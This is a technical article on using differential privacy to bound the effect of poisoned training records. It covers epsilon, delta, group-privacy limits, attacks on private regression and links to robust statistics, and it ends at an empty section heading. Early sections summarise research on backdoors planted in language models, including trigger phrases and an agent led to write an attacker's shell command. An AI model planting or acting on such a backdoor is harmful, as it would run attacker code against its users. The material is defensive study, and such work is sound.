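# Differential privacy as a defence against data poisoning: epsilon, delta and composition across runs

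## What differential privacy guarantees and why it matters for poisoned data

A randomised computation on a dataset is differentially private if adding, removing or changing any one record can change the probability of any result by only a limited amount. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006) so that the holder of a sensitive database could publish facts about a population while protecting each person in it. Training a machine-learning model is also a computation on a dataset. If the training is differentially private, the limit applies to every record, including one that an attacker has planted. Researchers have therefore studied differential privacy as a defence against data poisoning, the corruption of training data to corrupt the model.

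### Training on data that strangers can write

Developers of large models take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to poison training data. An outsider can leave corrupted files on the web for a crawler to collect, or send them directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server, each participant controls its own data and updates.

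NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning mainly by what the attacker wants. An availability attack makes the whole model too inaccurate to use. Researchers did this to a spam filter by feeding it spam full of words from legitimate mail, after which the filter blocked legitimate mail too. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. For example, someone uploaded many near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify that family. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The earliest published backdoor, from 2017, added a small patch and a false label to some training images, and the classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class.

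A backdoor attack can succeed with very few poisoned records. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

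Researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic let their attacker control a larger share of the pretraining text, 0.1%, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026). Their backdoor survived later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. For 92.7% of triggered prompts, at least one of 32 samples from a 4-billion-parameter agent contained the attacker's shell command, so the rate for a single run could be as low as 8%. Even that rate would be serious if the agent could execute the commands it writes. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets can lead to remote code execution through coding agents.

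One defence against poisoning is to find the poisoned records and delete them. An early filter that NIST describes drops any record that lowers the model's accuracy. This catches crude sabotage but misses a well-made backdoor, which doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other filters look for outliers. NIST judges that these work better when the attacker controls a large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. It also cites a result that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

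Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, so the defender does not have to tell good records from bad. Soon after differential privacy was defined, Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Our Data, Ourselves* that a participant has little incentive to misrepresent her own entry, because one false value cannot substantially change the probability of any outcome. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proposed differential privacy as a defence against poisoning in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, and NIST remarks that the protection "follows directly from the definition". Goldblum and colleagues credit private training with only "a degree of resistance" when the attacker alters a small number of samples. The protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, and *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences interact, also reproduces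 this pattern.

### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm, here the whole training procedure from dataset to finished model. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which means that they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

M(D) is the model that M produces when run on D. It varies from run to run because M makes random choices. S is any collection of models, such as all models that label one particular ransomware file harmless, or all models that print gibberish after a certain phrase. Epsilon (ε ≥ 0) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (0 ≤ δ < 1) is an additive slack. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

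In the inequality, let D contain the planted record and let D′ be the same data without it. The probability of a bad model after poisoning is then at most e^ε times its probability on clean data, plus δ. The defender does not need to know which record is malicious or which bad outcome the attacker wants. However, the guarantee only limits how much the planted record can raise the probability of a bad model, so it does not help if clean data would often produce that model anyway.

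The definition applies to every pair of neighbouring datasets, with no averaging over likely datasets or typical records, and its probabilities come only from the coin tosses inside M. The privacy guarantee therefore holds for unusual people and against a snooper with any amount of outside knowledge. A defence against poisoning needs the same property, because an attacker will look for the most damaging record, and a bound that held only for typical records would not cover it. D and D′ are also interchangeable, so P(M(D) ∈ S) is at least e^−ε · (P(M(D′) ∈ S) − δ), which limits how far the attacker can reduce the probability of good models.

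M has to be random. If a deterministic training procedure gives different models on two datasets, and one dataset is changed record by record into the other, at least one of those changes must alter the model. Some model then has probability one on one of two neighbouring datasets and zero on the other, which violates the guarantee for any finite ε and any δ below one. A deterministic procedure can therefore satisfy the guarantee only if it ignores its data. Ordinary training uses random starting weights and shuffled batches, but this randomness comes with no proven limit on the ratio between a model's probabilities on neighbouring datasets.

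"Differ in one record" has two meanings, and an ε is ambiguous by a factor of two unless the meaning is stated. Under the add/remove relation, one dataset is the other plus one extra record, while under the replacement relation, both have the same size and one record has different contents. The 2006 paper used replacement, but Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) switched to add/remove in the journal version. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so applying the inequality twice turns an add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) into a replacement guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). At ε = 1, the permitted factor rises from 2.72 to 7.39. An attacker who publishes a new web page adds a record, while one who edits a page already in the crawl replaces a record, so the defender should quote the guarantee that matches the attack.

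### How much protection a given epsilon buys

The factor e^ε is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. How much protection a given factor provides depends on how likely the outcome was to begin with. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) give the resulting cap for pure differential privacy in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. If an outcome has probability p on one dataset, its probability on a neighbouring dataset is at most the smaller of e^ε · p and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − p). The second expression comes from applying the definition to the event that the outcome does not occur. The caps for a single planted record are as follows.

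| Probability of the bad outcome on clean data | Cap at ε = 0.1 | Cap at ε = 1 | Cap at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.027% | 30% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.97% |
| 50% | 55% | 82% | 99.98% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee still limits the probability of outcomes that are very rare on clean data, but it places almost no limit on the others. Rare outcomes are also the reason the definition limits the ratio between probabilities, not the difference. A rule that limited one record to changing any probability by at most 0.01 would still let an outcome's probability rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%.

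Epsilon can also be too small to be useful. It takes at most n replacements to turn any dataset of n records into any other of the same size, so if ε is far below 1/n, M behaves almost identically on all of them and learns nothing. There is no agreed threshold between these extremes. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) reports that the inventors of differential privacy regard an ε of at most 1 as "safe". *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes Dwork and co-authors as saying that reasoning about what the guarantee means "becomes unsound" when ε is large.

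Organisations still publish large values of ε. For the redistricting data from its 2020 census, the US Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a factor of about 328 million. Terada and colleagues examined how well an observer could tell from the published tables which of two neighbouring databases produced them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the published ε and δ allow a detection rate of nearly 100%. However, the Bureau tracked the noise in a more detailed form and converted it to a single pair of numbers only at the end. Using the detailed form, Terada and colleagues found that at the same false alarm rate the guarantee is as strict as pure differential privacy with ε of about 4.25, which caps detection at roughly 70%. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), a US government publication, also covers the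 loss of information in such summaries.

The same inequality limits both the observer and the poisoner. For the observer, the false alarm rate replaces the probability of the bad outcome on clean data. A large reported ε therefore does not show that a model resists poisoning, but it does not show that the model is vulnerable either, because the true limit may be much tighter than the reported one.

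### Two small mechanisms

Social scientists were using randomised response, a differentially private survey method, decades before anyone defined differential privacy. To ask about an embarrassing habit, an interviewer has each respondent toss a coin in secret. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The probability of a "yes" is therefore 3/4 if she has the habit and 1/4 if she does not, and these probabilities are reversed for a "no". Changing her true answer changes the probability of either response by a factor of at most 3, so this scheme satisfies the definition under replacement with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and δ = 0.

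The survey can still estimate how common the habit is. If a share q of the population has the habit, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + q/2, so the interviewer subtracts 1/4 from the observed share and doubles the result. The randomness in the answers makes this estimate noisy. With 10,000 respondents, the estimated number of people with the habit has a standard deviation of about 87.

A trusted party that holds the true answers can do much better by adding noise once, to the total. The amount of noise required depends on the quantity's sensitivity, Δ, which is the largest change in the quantity between any two neighbouring datasets. The sensitivity of a count is 1, because one record can raise or lower it by at most 1. Sensitivity depends on the question, not on the particular data. The Laplace mechanism releases the true value plus noise y drawn from the density (1/2b) · exp(−|y|/b),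 with b = Δ/ε. At ε = ln 3, the standard deviation of this noise for a count is about 1.3, compared with 87 for randomised response, and does not grow with the number of respondents.

We can prove this by comparing the densities of an output t on the two datasets. These are proportional to exp(−|t − f(D)|/b) and exp(−|t − f(D′)|/b), where f is the quantity. By the triangle inequality, their ratio is at most exp(|f(D) − f(D′)|/b), which is at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε. Integrating over all t in a set S gives the definition with δ = 0.

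Suppose a mail service blocks a sender after 101 complaints, and a sender has 100 genuine ones. Without noise, one fake complaint raises the probability of a block from 0 to 1. If the service adds Laplace noise with ε = 1 to the count and blocks when the result exceeds 100.5, the fake complaint raises the probability from 30% to 70%. With ε = 0.1, it raises the probability only from 48% to 52%.

The noise makes the decision depend less on any single complaint, though the fake one still raises the expected count by one. An honest 101st complaint loses just as much influence. At ε = 0.1, the service's decision on a count this close to the threshold is little better than chance. NIST gives a similar warning about the defence in general: differentially private models may be less accurate, and each application has to weigh that against the robustness.

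Some quantities have no finite sensitivity. If incomes have no upper limit, an attacker can shift their sum by any amount by planting one record with a large enough income, and no fixed amount of noise can hide every such change. The standard fix is to clip every value to a chosen maximum before summing, which makes that maximum the sensitivity. Private training of neural networks similarly clips each record's gradient.

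### Delta and Gaussian noise

Under pure differential privacy, an outcome that is possible on one dataset must also be possible on every neighbouring dataset. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues relaxed this requirement by adding the δ term in a paper published within three months of the original definition. They wanted the definition to cover earlier results on Gaussian noise, which cannot satisfy pure differential privacy.

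If δ is too large, people's records can be exposed even when ε = 0, the strictest value. For example, an algorithm might publish each record in full with probability δ and otherwise publish nothing about it. Adding one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Yet on n records it exposes nδ people on average, or one person per release when δ = 1/n. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues reject this kind of "lottery", in which a few people lose all their privacy so that the average looks good. δ should therefore be far below 1/n.

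A similar example for training is a procedure that picks one record uniformly at random and lets it determine the entire model. This procedure satisfies the definition under replacement with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. An attacker who controls one record among a million therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of getting any model he likes. The case for a tiny δ is somewhat weaker for poisoning than for privacy, because the attacker succeeds only if his own record is picked, whereas a leak of anyone's record breaches privacy. A tiny δ still matters, because the slack it allows grows with the number of records the attacker controls, and in the general bound it grows faster than proportionally.

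The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the output. Its sensitivity Δ is the largest Euclidean distance between the outputs on neighbouring datasets, while the Laplace mechanism uses the largest sum of absolute changes. For long vectors, the Euclidean distance can be much smaller than the sum. If one record can change each of a million coordinates by 1, the sum is a million and the Euclidean distance is a thousand. This is one reason why private training, which has long gradient vectors, uses Gaussian noise.

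To see why δ cannot be zero, take a count of 100 or 101 again. The ratio of the two densities at an output t is exp((2t − 201)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit as t grows. Outputs far out in the tail are very unlikely under either count, but no finite ε covers them all, and δ has to pay for the remainder. With μ = Δ/σ and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the smallest δ that goes with a given ε is

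δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues gave a simpler rule for sensitivity 1 and ε up to 1: a noise variance of at least 2 ln(2/δ)/ε². For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this rule sets σ at 4.94, while the exact formula gives 3.73. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the classical calibration is far from tight when ε is small and cannot extend to large ε, and that exact calibration saves at least a third of the variance. The old rule therefore reduces accuracy by adding more noise than the stated ε and δ require.

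With Gaussian noise, the ε bound fails with probability greater than δ, although δ is often described as the probability of failure, including in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*. In the example just given, with σ = 3.73, the probability of an output whose ratio exceeds e^ε is Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ), about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, or sixteen times δ. Most of these failures are mild, with a ratio only somewhat above e^ε. Terada and colleagues add that with Gaussian noise an impossible outcome never becomes possible, which the pair (ε, δ) alone does not guarantee. A procedure that lets a random record dictate the model can meet the same ε and δ as one that adds Gaussian noise, but an attacker gains much more when its bound fails.

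### What happens after training

Once M has produced a model, no computation on the model alone can weaken the guarantee. Let g be any such computation, and let T be the set of models that g sends into a set S. Then g(M(D)) lies in S exactly when M(D) lies in T, so the original inequality for T also holds for g(M(D)) and S, with the same ε and δ. Such computations include compressing the model, ranking its answers and publishing explanations of its decisions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, uses this argument and adds that the protection covers only training records, not the private questions that users later ask the model.

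For a backdoor, g is running the model on a triggered input. The attacker can inspect the finished model for as long as he likes before choosing the input, and this does not change the cap on his chances of success. The guarantee does not protect against an attacker who edits the finished weights, because he needs no poisoned record.

Further training also counts as a computation on the model, as long as it does not use the original data again. If it does, the privacy losses add up and use more of the privacy budget. If it uses fresh data, the guarantee for the original records still holds, but the fresh records need their own. A developer who pretrains without differential privacy and adds it only at fine-tuning has a bound on the effect of poisoned fine-tuning records, but not on the effect of documents planted in the pretraining text.

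## From a privacy budget to a limit on the attacker

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, but an attacker who can plant one record can usually plant more. Group privacy, which follows from the definition alone, extends the guarantee to k records. With it, ε and δ set a limit on what k poisoned records can achieve, and this limit rises exponentially with k.

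### Changing one record at a time

Suppose an attacker makes k changes to a clean dataset D₀. Making them one at a time gives a chain D₀, D₁, …, D_k in which each dataset is a neighbour of the next. Let p_j be the probability that training on D_j produces a model in some bad set S. The definition limits every step:

p_j ≤ e^ε · p_(j−1) + δ.

The second step multiplies the slack from the first step by e^ε and then adds its own, so the limit after two steps is e^(2ε) · p₀ + e^ε · δ + δ. After k steps the slack is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), a geometric series, and the limit becomes

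p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The chain is only a device used in the proof. The bound still holds if an attacker plants all k records at once and designs them to work together, because the limit on each step covers the worst possible record.

The table applies the formula to a bad outcome that has probability 0.001 on clean data, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column is for one mechanism, a count with Gaussian noise.

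| Poisoned records | Cap at ε = 0.1 | Cap at ε = 1 | Cap for Gaussian noise that just meets ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 15% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 0.21% | none | 11% |
| 10 | 0.29% | none | 34% |
| 50 | 16% | none | nearly 100% |

At ε = 1 and k = 7, the first term alone is e⁷ · 0.001 = 1.097, which does not constrain a probability because it is above one. Applying the formula to the event that the bad outcome does not occur caps the probability of the bad outcome at only 99.9%. As a rule of thumb, the factor e^(kε) stays below e as long as the attacker has fewer than 1/ε records. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 70 billion for 250 documents, the number that was enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

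The slack, δ, also grows quickly with the number of poisoned records. At ε = 1, ten poisoned records multiply δ by about 12,800, so if δ starts at 10⁻⁵, an outcome that never occurs on clean data could have a probability as high as 13%. With 13 records, the slack alone exceeds one.

*Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) states the same lemma for the add/remove relation, under which each replacement counts as two changes. An attacker who edits three pages in the crawl therefore has k = 6. At ε = 1, this makes the cap in the example 41%.

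Some training pipelines draw their training set from a larger pool with replacement, so one planted row can appear several times, and each copy counts as a record. A lemma in *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) gives the limit for one row as the group-privacy limit for r records, plus the probability that the row appears more than r times. If a pipeline makes as many draws as the pool has rows, the probability that a given row appears more than seven times is about one in 100,000. With r = 7, the limit in the example is then about 0.21% at ε = 0.1, but there is no useful limit at ε = 1.

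### Tighter limits for a known mechanism

The general formula uses only the pair (ε, δ), and a defender who knows how the algorithm adds noise can often prove a tighter limit. The last column of the table is for a count plus Gaussian noise with σ = 3.73, the smallest value that meets ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding k records moves the count by at most k, which is k/σ standard deviations of the noise. If an outcome has probability p on clean data, this shift can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + k/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Seven records can therefore raise a probability of 0.1% to at most 11%, whereas the general formula gives no limit for seven records.

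Private training also draws a random batch of records at each step, which further reduces a group's influence. In Poisson sampling, each record enters a batch independently with probability q, so a batch contains on average mq records from a group of m. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) gives an example in which a batch contains at most five of a group's 100 records with probability at least 93%, and argues that noise roughly proportional to mq can then protect the group. The remaining probability of up to 7% is far larger than any acceptable δ, so the example explains the effect but does not prove a guarantee.

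*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) proves tight group limits for a sampled step with Gaussian noise, Laplace noise or randomised response. The proof weights each possible number of group members in the batch by its binomial probability. These limits cover one step, but a poisoned record that misses one batch may well enter a later one, so the defender still has to add up the privacy losses over all training steps.

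### A limit on the attacker's objective

An attacker's goal may be a matter of degree, such as how far the model moves towards a target. Ma, Zhu and Hsu extended the limit to such goals in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Their attacker knows the full training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the noise the algorithm will draw. He can alter, add or delete at most k records.

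The attacker has a cost function C that gives each model a number, and he prefers lower numbers. Because the model is random, he tries to minimise the expected cost J(D̃) = E[C(M(D̃))], where D̃ is the poisoned dataset. In a parameter-targeting attack, C is half the squared distance between the model's weights and the weights he wants. In a label-targeting attack, C is the model's average loss on chosen inputs with the attacker's labels. In a label-aversion attack, C is minus the loss on correctly labelled inputs, so a low cost means large errors.

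For an ε-differentially private learner with δ = 0, Theorem 1 gives

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D) if C is never negative,

J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D) if C is never positive.

For one changed record, the proof of the first line starts from the expected cost J(D), which equals the integral of P(C(M(D)) > a) over all a ≥ 0. For each a, the models whose cost exceeds a form a set, so differential privacy limits that probability to at most e^ε · P(C(M(D̃)) > a). Integrating both sides gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D̃). Repeating this for each of the k changes and rearranging gives the factor e^(−kε). The proof of the second line is the same, but uses the sets of models whose cost is less than a.

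The second line also limits the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If C is the negative of this rate, the expected success rate after poisoning is at most e^(kε) times what it would be with clean training.

The two lines can give very different bounds for the same attacker, because adding a constant to C changes the bound but not his preferences. Suppose an attack succeeds on clean data with probability 0.001. If C is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the first line guarantees only a failure probability of at least 0.999 · e^(−kε). If C is 0 for failure and −1 for success, the second line caps the probability of success at 0.001 · e^(kε), which is much more informative when kε is small. A defender can compute both bounds and use the stricter one.

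It follows as a corollary that an attacker must change at least (1/ε) · ln τ records to cut a non-negative cost by a factor of τ. For τ = 100, the minimum is 47 records at ε = 0.1, five at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8, though a real attack may need many more.

When δ is positive, the theorem needs an upper limit C̄ on the size of the cost. Each tail probability can now differ by an extra δ, and integrating δ over an unlimited range of costs would give infinity. In terms of the attack, δ may be the probability that one record dictates the whole model, and if a model's cost can be arbitrarily large, even a very rare event can change the average by any amount. With a = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1), Theorem 4 gives

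J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + a) − a for costs between 0 and C̄,

J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · (J(D) − a) + a for costs between −C̄ and 0.

The theorem is correct, but equations 16 to 18 in the proof of the second line have misprinted signs, with e^(−ε) in place of e^ε and e^(−kε) in place of e^(kε).

With pure differential privacy, the attacker cannot reduce a positive expected cost to zero. With δ > 0, the first line falls to zero at a finite k. If training on clean data always gives the maximum cost and δ = 10⁻⁵, this happens at 93 records for ε = 0.1, 13 for ε = 1 and three for ε = 8. From that point, the guarantee no longer rules out a perfect attack.

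### Attacks on private regression

Ma, Zhu and Hsu also built attacks to test how close an attacker can get to this theoretical limit. They attacked logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. They used two methods to make each model differentially private. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the function that training minimises, while output perturbation trains as usual and then adds noise to the trained weights.

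The attacker first chooses which k records to alter and then adjusts them by gradient descent. He uses the trained model's optimality condition to compute how its weights would shift if a record moved slightly, and therefore which way to move each record. After every step, he moves the record back into the permitted range of values so that it does not stand out.

The attacker could choose records in two ways. "Shallow" selection takes the k records with the largest initial gradients. "Deep" selection first lets every record move, with a penalty for distance, and then keeps the k that moved most. The attacker could also average over the learner's noise, or ignore it and attack the ordinary learner as a stand-in. Of the four combinations, deep selection with averaging generally worked best.

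On a synthetic set of 317 points with ε = 0.1, altering ten records achieved little. The attacker's objective, which the attacker tries to minimise, was −0.60 for label aversion, 0.49 for label targeting and 3.43 for parameter targeting, compared with −1.79, 0.32 and 1.20 when the attacker could alter all 317 points. It fell steadily as the number of records the attacker could alter rose from 20 to 100.

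The poisoned data also differed from the data an attacker might naively have copied. In the parameter-targeting attack, the target weights came from ordinary logistic regression on a second dataset. Training the private learner on that dataset gave an expected cost of 2.12, compared with 1.08 for the poisoned data, because the attack optimised the average over the noise and copying the dataset does not.

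Two further experiments used real data. One dataset described the spines of 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker wanted a private classifier with ε = 0.1 to label ten similar abnormal patients as normal. Against both privacy methods, altering up to 100 records, almost a third of the dataset, brought the average loss on his chosen labels below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a classifier that is undecided between the two labels. The other dataset contained 1,598 red wines, and the attacker wanted a wine of the lowest quality to receive the highest score. At ε = 1, altering 100 records, or 6.3% of the data, brought him substantially closer to that goal.

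In all these experiments the attacks fell short of the theoretical limit. Ma, Zhu and Hsu offer two explanations. The limit is derived from the privacy guarantee alone, so an analysis of the particular learner might give a tighter one. Alternatively, the attacks may be too weak, and a better attacker would come closer to the limit.

The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because the bound is so loose at the values tested. In the wine experiment, kε = 100, so the theorem would allow the attacker to divide his cost by about 10⁴³. In another test with k = 100, the cost approached the bound as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The bound had almost no room to fall over that range, because for a non-negative cost it is already below 0.005% of the clean cost at ε = 0.1. The attack improved because the learner added less noise. This supports the general claim that weaker privacy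 makes poisoning easier, but it is little evidence that the exponential rate is right or wrong.

### The limit is relative to clean training

Like the guarantee for a single record, all these bounds are relative to what the same algorithm would do with clean data, so they don't guarantee that the model is accurate or safe. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model is unaffected by any number of poisoned records, but it is useless, and the model could still be dangerous.

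To turn a bound into an actual probability, the defender needs the starting probability p₀, which he usually does not know. To show with 95% confidence that p₀ is below 0.1%, he would need about 3,000 independent clean training runs with no bad outcomes. He would also need data that he knows to be clean, and if he had enough of it, he could just train on that.

For a backdoor, he would also need to know which behaviour to look for. It is often reasonable to assume that a model trained on clean text will almost never print gibberish after an arbitrary phrase. The same assumption is less reasonable for behaviour that models learn from ordinary data, such as agreeing with a user's mistake or writing insecure code.

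"Clean" here means only that the k records are absent. The remaining data may contain mistakes, bias or another attacker's records, all of which count as part of the baseline. If two attackers plant k records each, a defender who wants to compare against data free of both has to apply the guarantee for 2k records.

### Private estimators tolerate some corruption

Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called robust estimation, since the 1960s. An estimator uses a sample to calculate some property of the population it came from, such as the mean. It is robust if its answer stays close to the true value after an adversary corrupts some of the sample. Robustness therefore guarantees accuracy, which the bounds above do not. Differential privacy can provide this guarantee only if the estimator is also accurate on clean data.

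Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, give a short proof that private estimators are robust. Suppose that, on clean data, an ε-differentially private estimator has an error above α with probability at most β. By group privacy, corrupting k records multiplies this probability by at most e^(kε). So for any γ between 0 and 1, if an attacker corrupts up to ln(1/γ)/ε records, the error still exceeds α with probability at most β/γ.

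For example, if ε = 1, β = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 10⁻⁴, the estimator still fails less than 1% of the time with nine corrupted records. The guarantee disappears when e^(kε) · β reaches one, at about ln(1/β)/ε corrupted records, which is nearly 14 here. With β = 0.1, it would disappear at three. The amount of corruption a private estimator can tolerate therefore depends as much on how rarely it fails as on ε.

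Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, prove a version for any private algorithm and any set of good outputs, including the case δ > 0. The number of corrupted records the algorithm can withstand is of the order of the smaller of ln(1/β)/ε and ln(1/δ)/(ε + (ln n)/n). They use this result to work out when an algorithm can withstand corruption of a constant fraction of its data, the usual aim in robust statistics.

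To withstand 100 corrupted records out of 10,000 at ε = 1 and still fail at most 1% of the time, an algorithm needs β of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. δ has to be similarly small, far below common choices such as 10⁻⁵. Nobody could confirm a failure rate as low as this β by experiment, so it has to be proved.

The usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable is to run it many times and combine the answers, but Georgiev and Hopkins point out that this leaks privacy. β falls exponentially with the number of runs r, so ln(1/β) grows in proportion to r. Under the simplest rule for adding privacy losses, the total ε does too, so the ratio ln(1/β)/ε hardly changes.

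Better algorithms do achieve very small failure rates. The best private estimators of the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution need a sample size that includes the term (d + ln(1/β))/(αε). Because ln(1/β) is added to d rather than multiplied by it, β can be as small as about e^(−αεn) when n is large and ε is no larger than α. Such an estimator can then withstand about ln(1/β)/ε = αn corrupted records, so if it is accurate to within α, it can tolerate corruption of roughly a fraction α of its data.

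Fast algorithms often lack this property. For example, Georgiev and Hopkins designed a simple, linear-time private method for finding the non-zero coordinates of a mean that has only s of them. It needs a sample size proportional to s² · ln(1/β), so for a fixed sample size, its guaranteed tolerance is inversely proportional to s². A much slower method needs a sample size proportional to s² + ln(1/β), and its privacy guarantee is strong enough to imply robustness to a nearly constant fraction of corrupted data.

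The same theorem gives evidence that some problems are hard to solve privately. If no fast algorithm can solve a problem robustly, none can solve it privately with a very small failure rate. One example is learning a parity function, which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain input bits are set. Fast private algorithms can do this, but Georgiev and Hopkins show that they cannot match the failure rates of slow ones unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

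### Turning robust estimators into private ones

Most research on the connection has gone in the other direction and used robust estimators to build private ones. Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, showed with several examples that robust estimators are a good starting point for this. In a longer version of the paper, Dwork and Lei (2008) compare the mean with the median. A single extreme value can move the mean of a sample by any amount but usually moves the median only slightly, so hiding one record's effect on the median takes less noise.

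Robustness usually holds only for typical data, but privacy has to hold for all data. If half the values in a dataset are 0 and the other half are 1,000, one record can move even the median a long way. Dwork and Lei solved this problem with propose-test-release. The algorithm proposes a limit on how far one record can move the answer and tests privately whether the dataset is safely within that limit. It releases a noisy answer if the test passes and gives no answer if it fails.

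For the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, the test counts how many records must change to move the answer into a different interval. It adds Laplace noise to this count and continues only if the result exceeds (ln n)² + 1, which is about 86 for 10,000 records. Privacy holds for every dataset, but the answer is accurate only if the population is well behaved.

Asi and colleagues show how to convert any robust estimator with a bounded range of answers into a private one. For each possible answer t, let len(t) be the smallest number of records that must be changed for the robust estimator to return t. The private algorithm picks t at random with probability proportional to e^(−len(t) · ε/2), in practice after some smoothing. Changing one record changes len(t) by at most one, so the choice is ε-differentially private. The result is accurate because an answer far from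 the truth would require many changes and is therefore very unlikely.

The robust estimator must withstand at least 2(d · ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β))/ε corrupted records, where d is the dimension of the answer, R limits its size and α₀ is the precision of the smoothing. The private version then has at most four times the error and twice the failure probability. With R/α₀ = 1,000, β = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1, the minimum is 42 records for a single number and about 1,410 for a vector of 100 numbers. The step from privacy to robustness does not depend on dimension in this way.

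Asi and colleagues combine both directions into an equivalence for estimates of a single number. Under mild conditions, the best error of a private estimator matches, up to a constant factor, that of an estimator that withstands about (ln n)/ε corrupted records. For d-dimensional estimates, their argument leaves a gap of about a factor of d.

In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) independently found the same conversion and examined its conditions more closely. Pure differential privacy requires the possible answers to lie in a bounded region, because otherwise the probabilities cannot add up to one. Allowing δ > 0 removes this condition but requires the robust estimator to behave stably on every dataset, not only on typical ones, although it may refuse to answer.

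The conversion can also be slow, since computing len(t) may require searching over a vast number of altered datasets. Hopkins and colleagues used a particular family of robust estimators to make it run in polynomial time for the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. They also found that the general conversion requires more data than necessary for estimating a mean so that no single coordinate is far off.

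*Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* considers a function known only through its outputs. Suppose the function returns "yes" or "no" and the private algorithm should withstand t corrupted records. The algorithm splits the data into t + 2 parts and evaluates the function on every pair of parts. Since t records can corrupt at most t parts, at least one pair is free of corruption. The algorithm then computes the smallest number of parts it would have to remove to eliminate every "yes". This number is 0 if all the outputs are "no" and at least t + 1 if all are "yes". One record can change it by at most one, so adding a little noise makes it private.

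The number t must be on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε. If constants are ignored, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ give t = 12, which means 14 parts and 91 pairs. If the function were a training run, the developer would have to train 91 models, each on a seventh of the data. Larger subsets would make each model more accurate but require more models. The paper proves that in many settings, any private algorithm that treats the function as a black box needs an impractically large number of evaluations.

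## Choosing the unit of protection and the target epsilon

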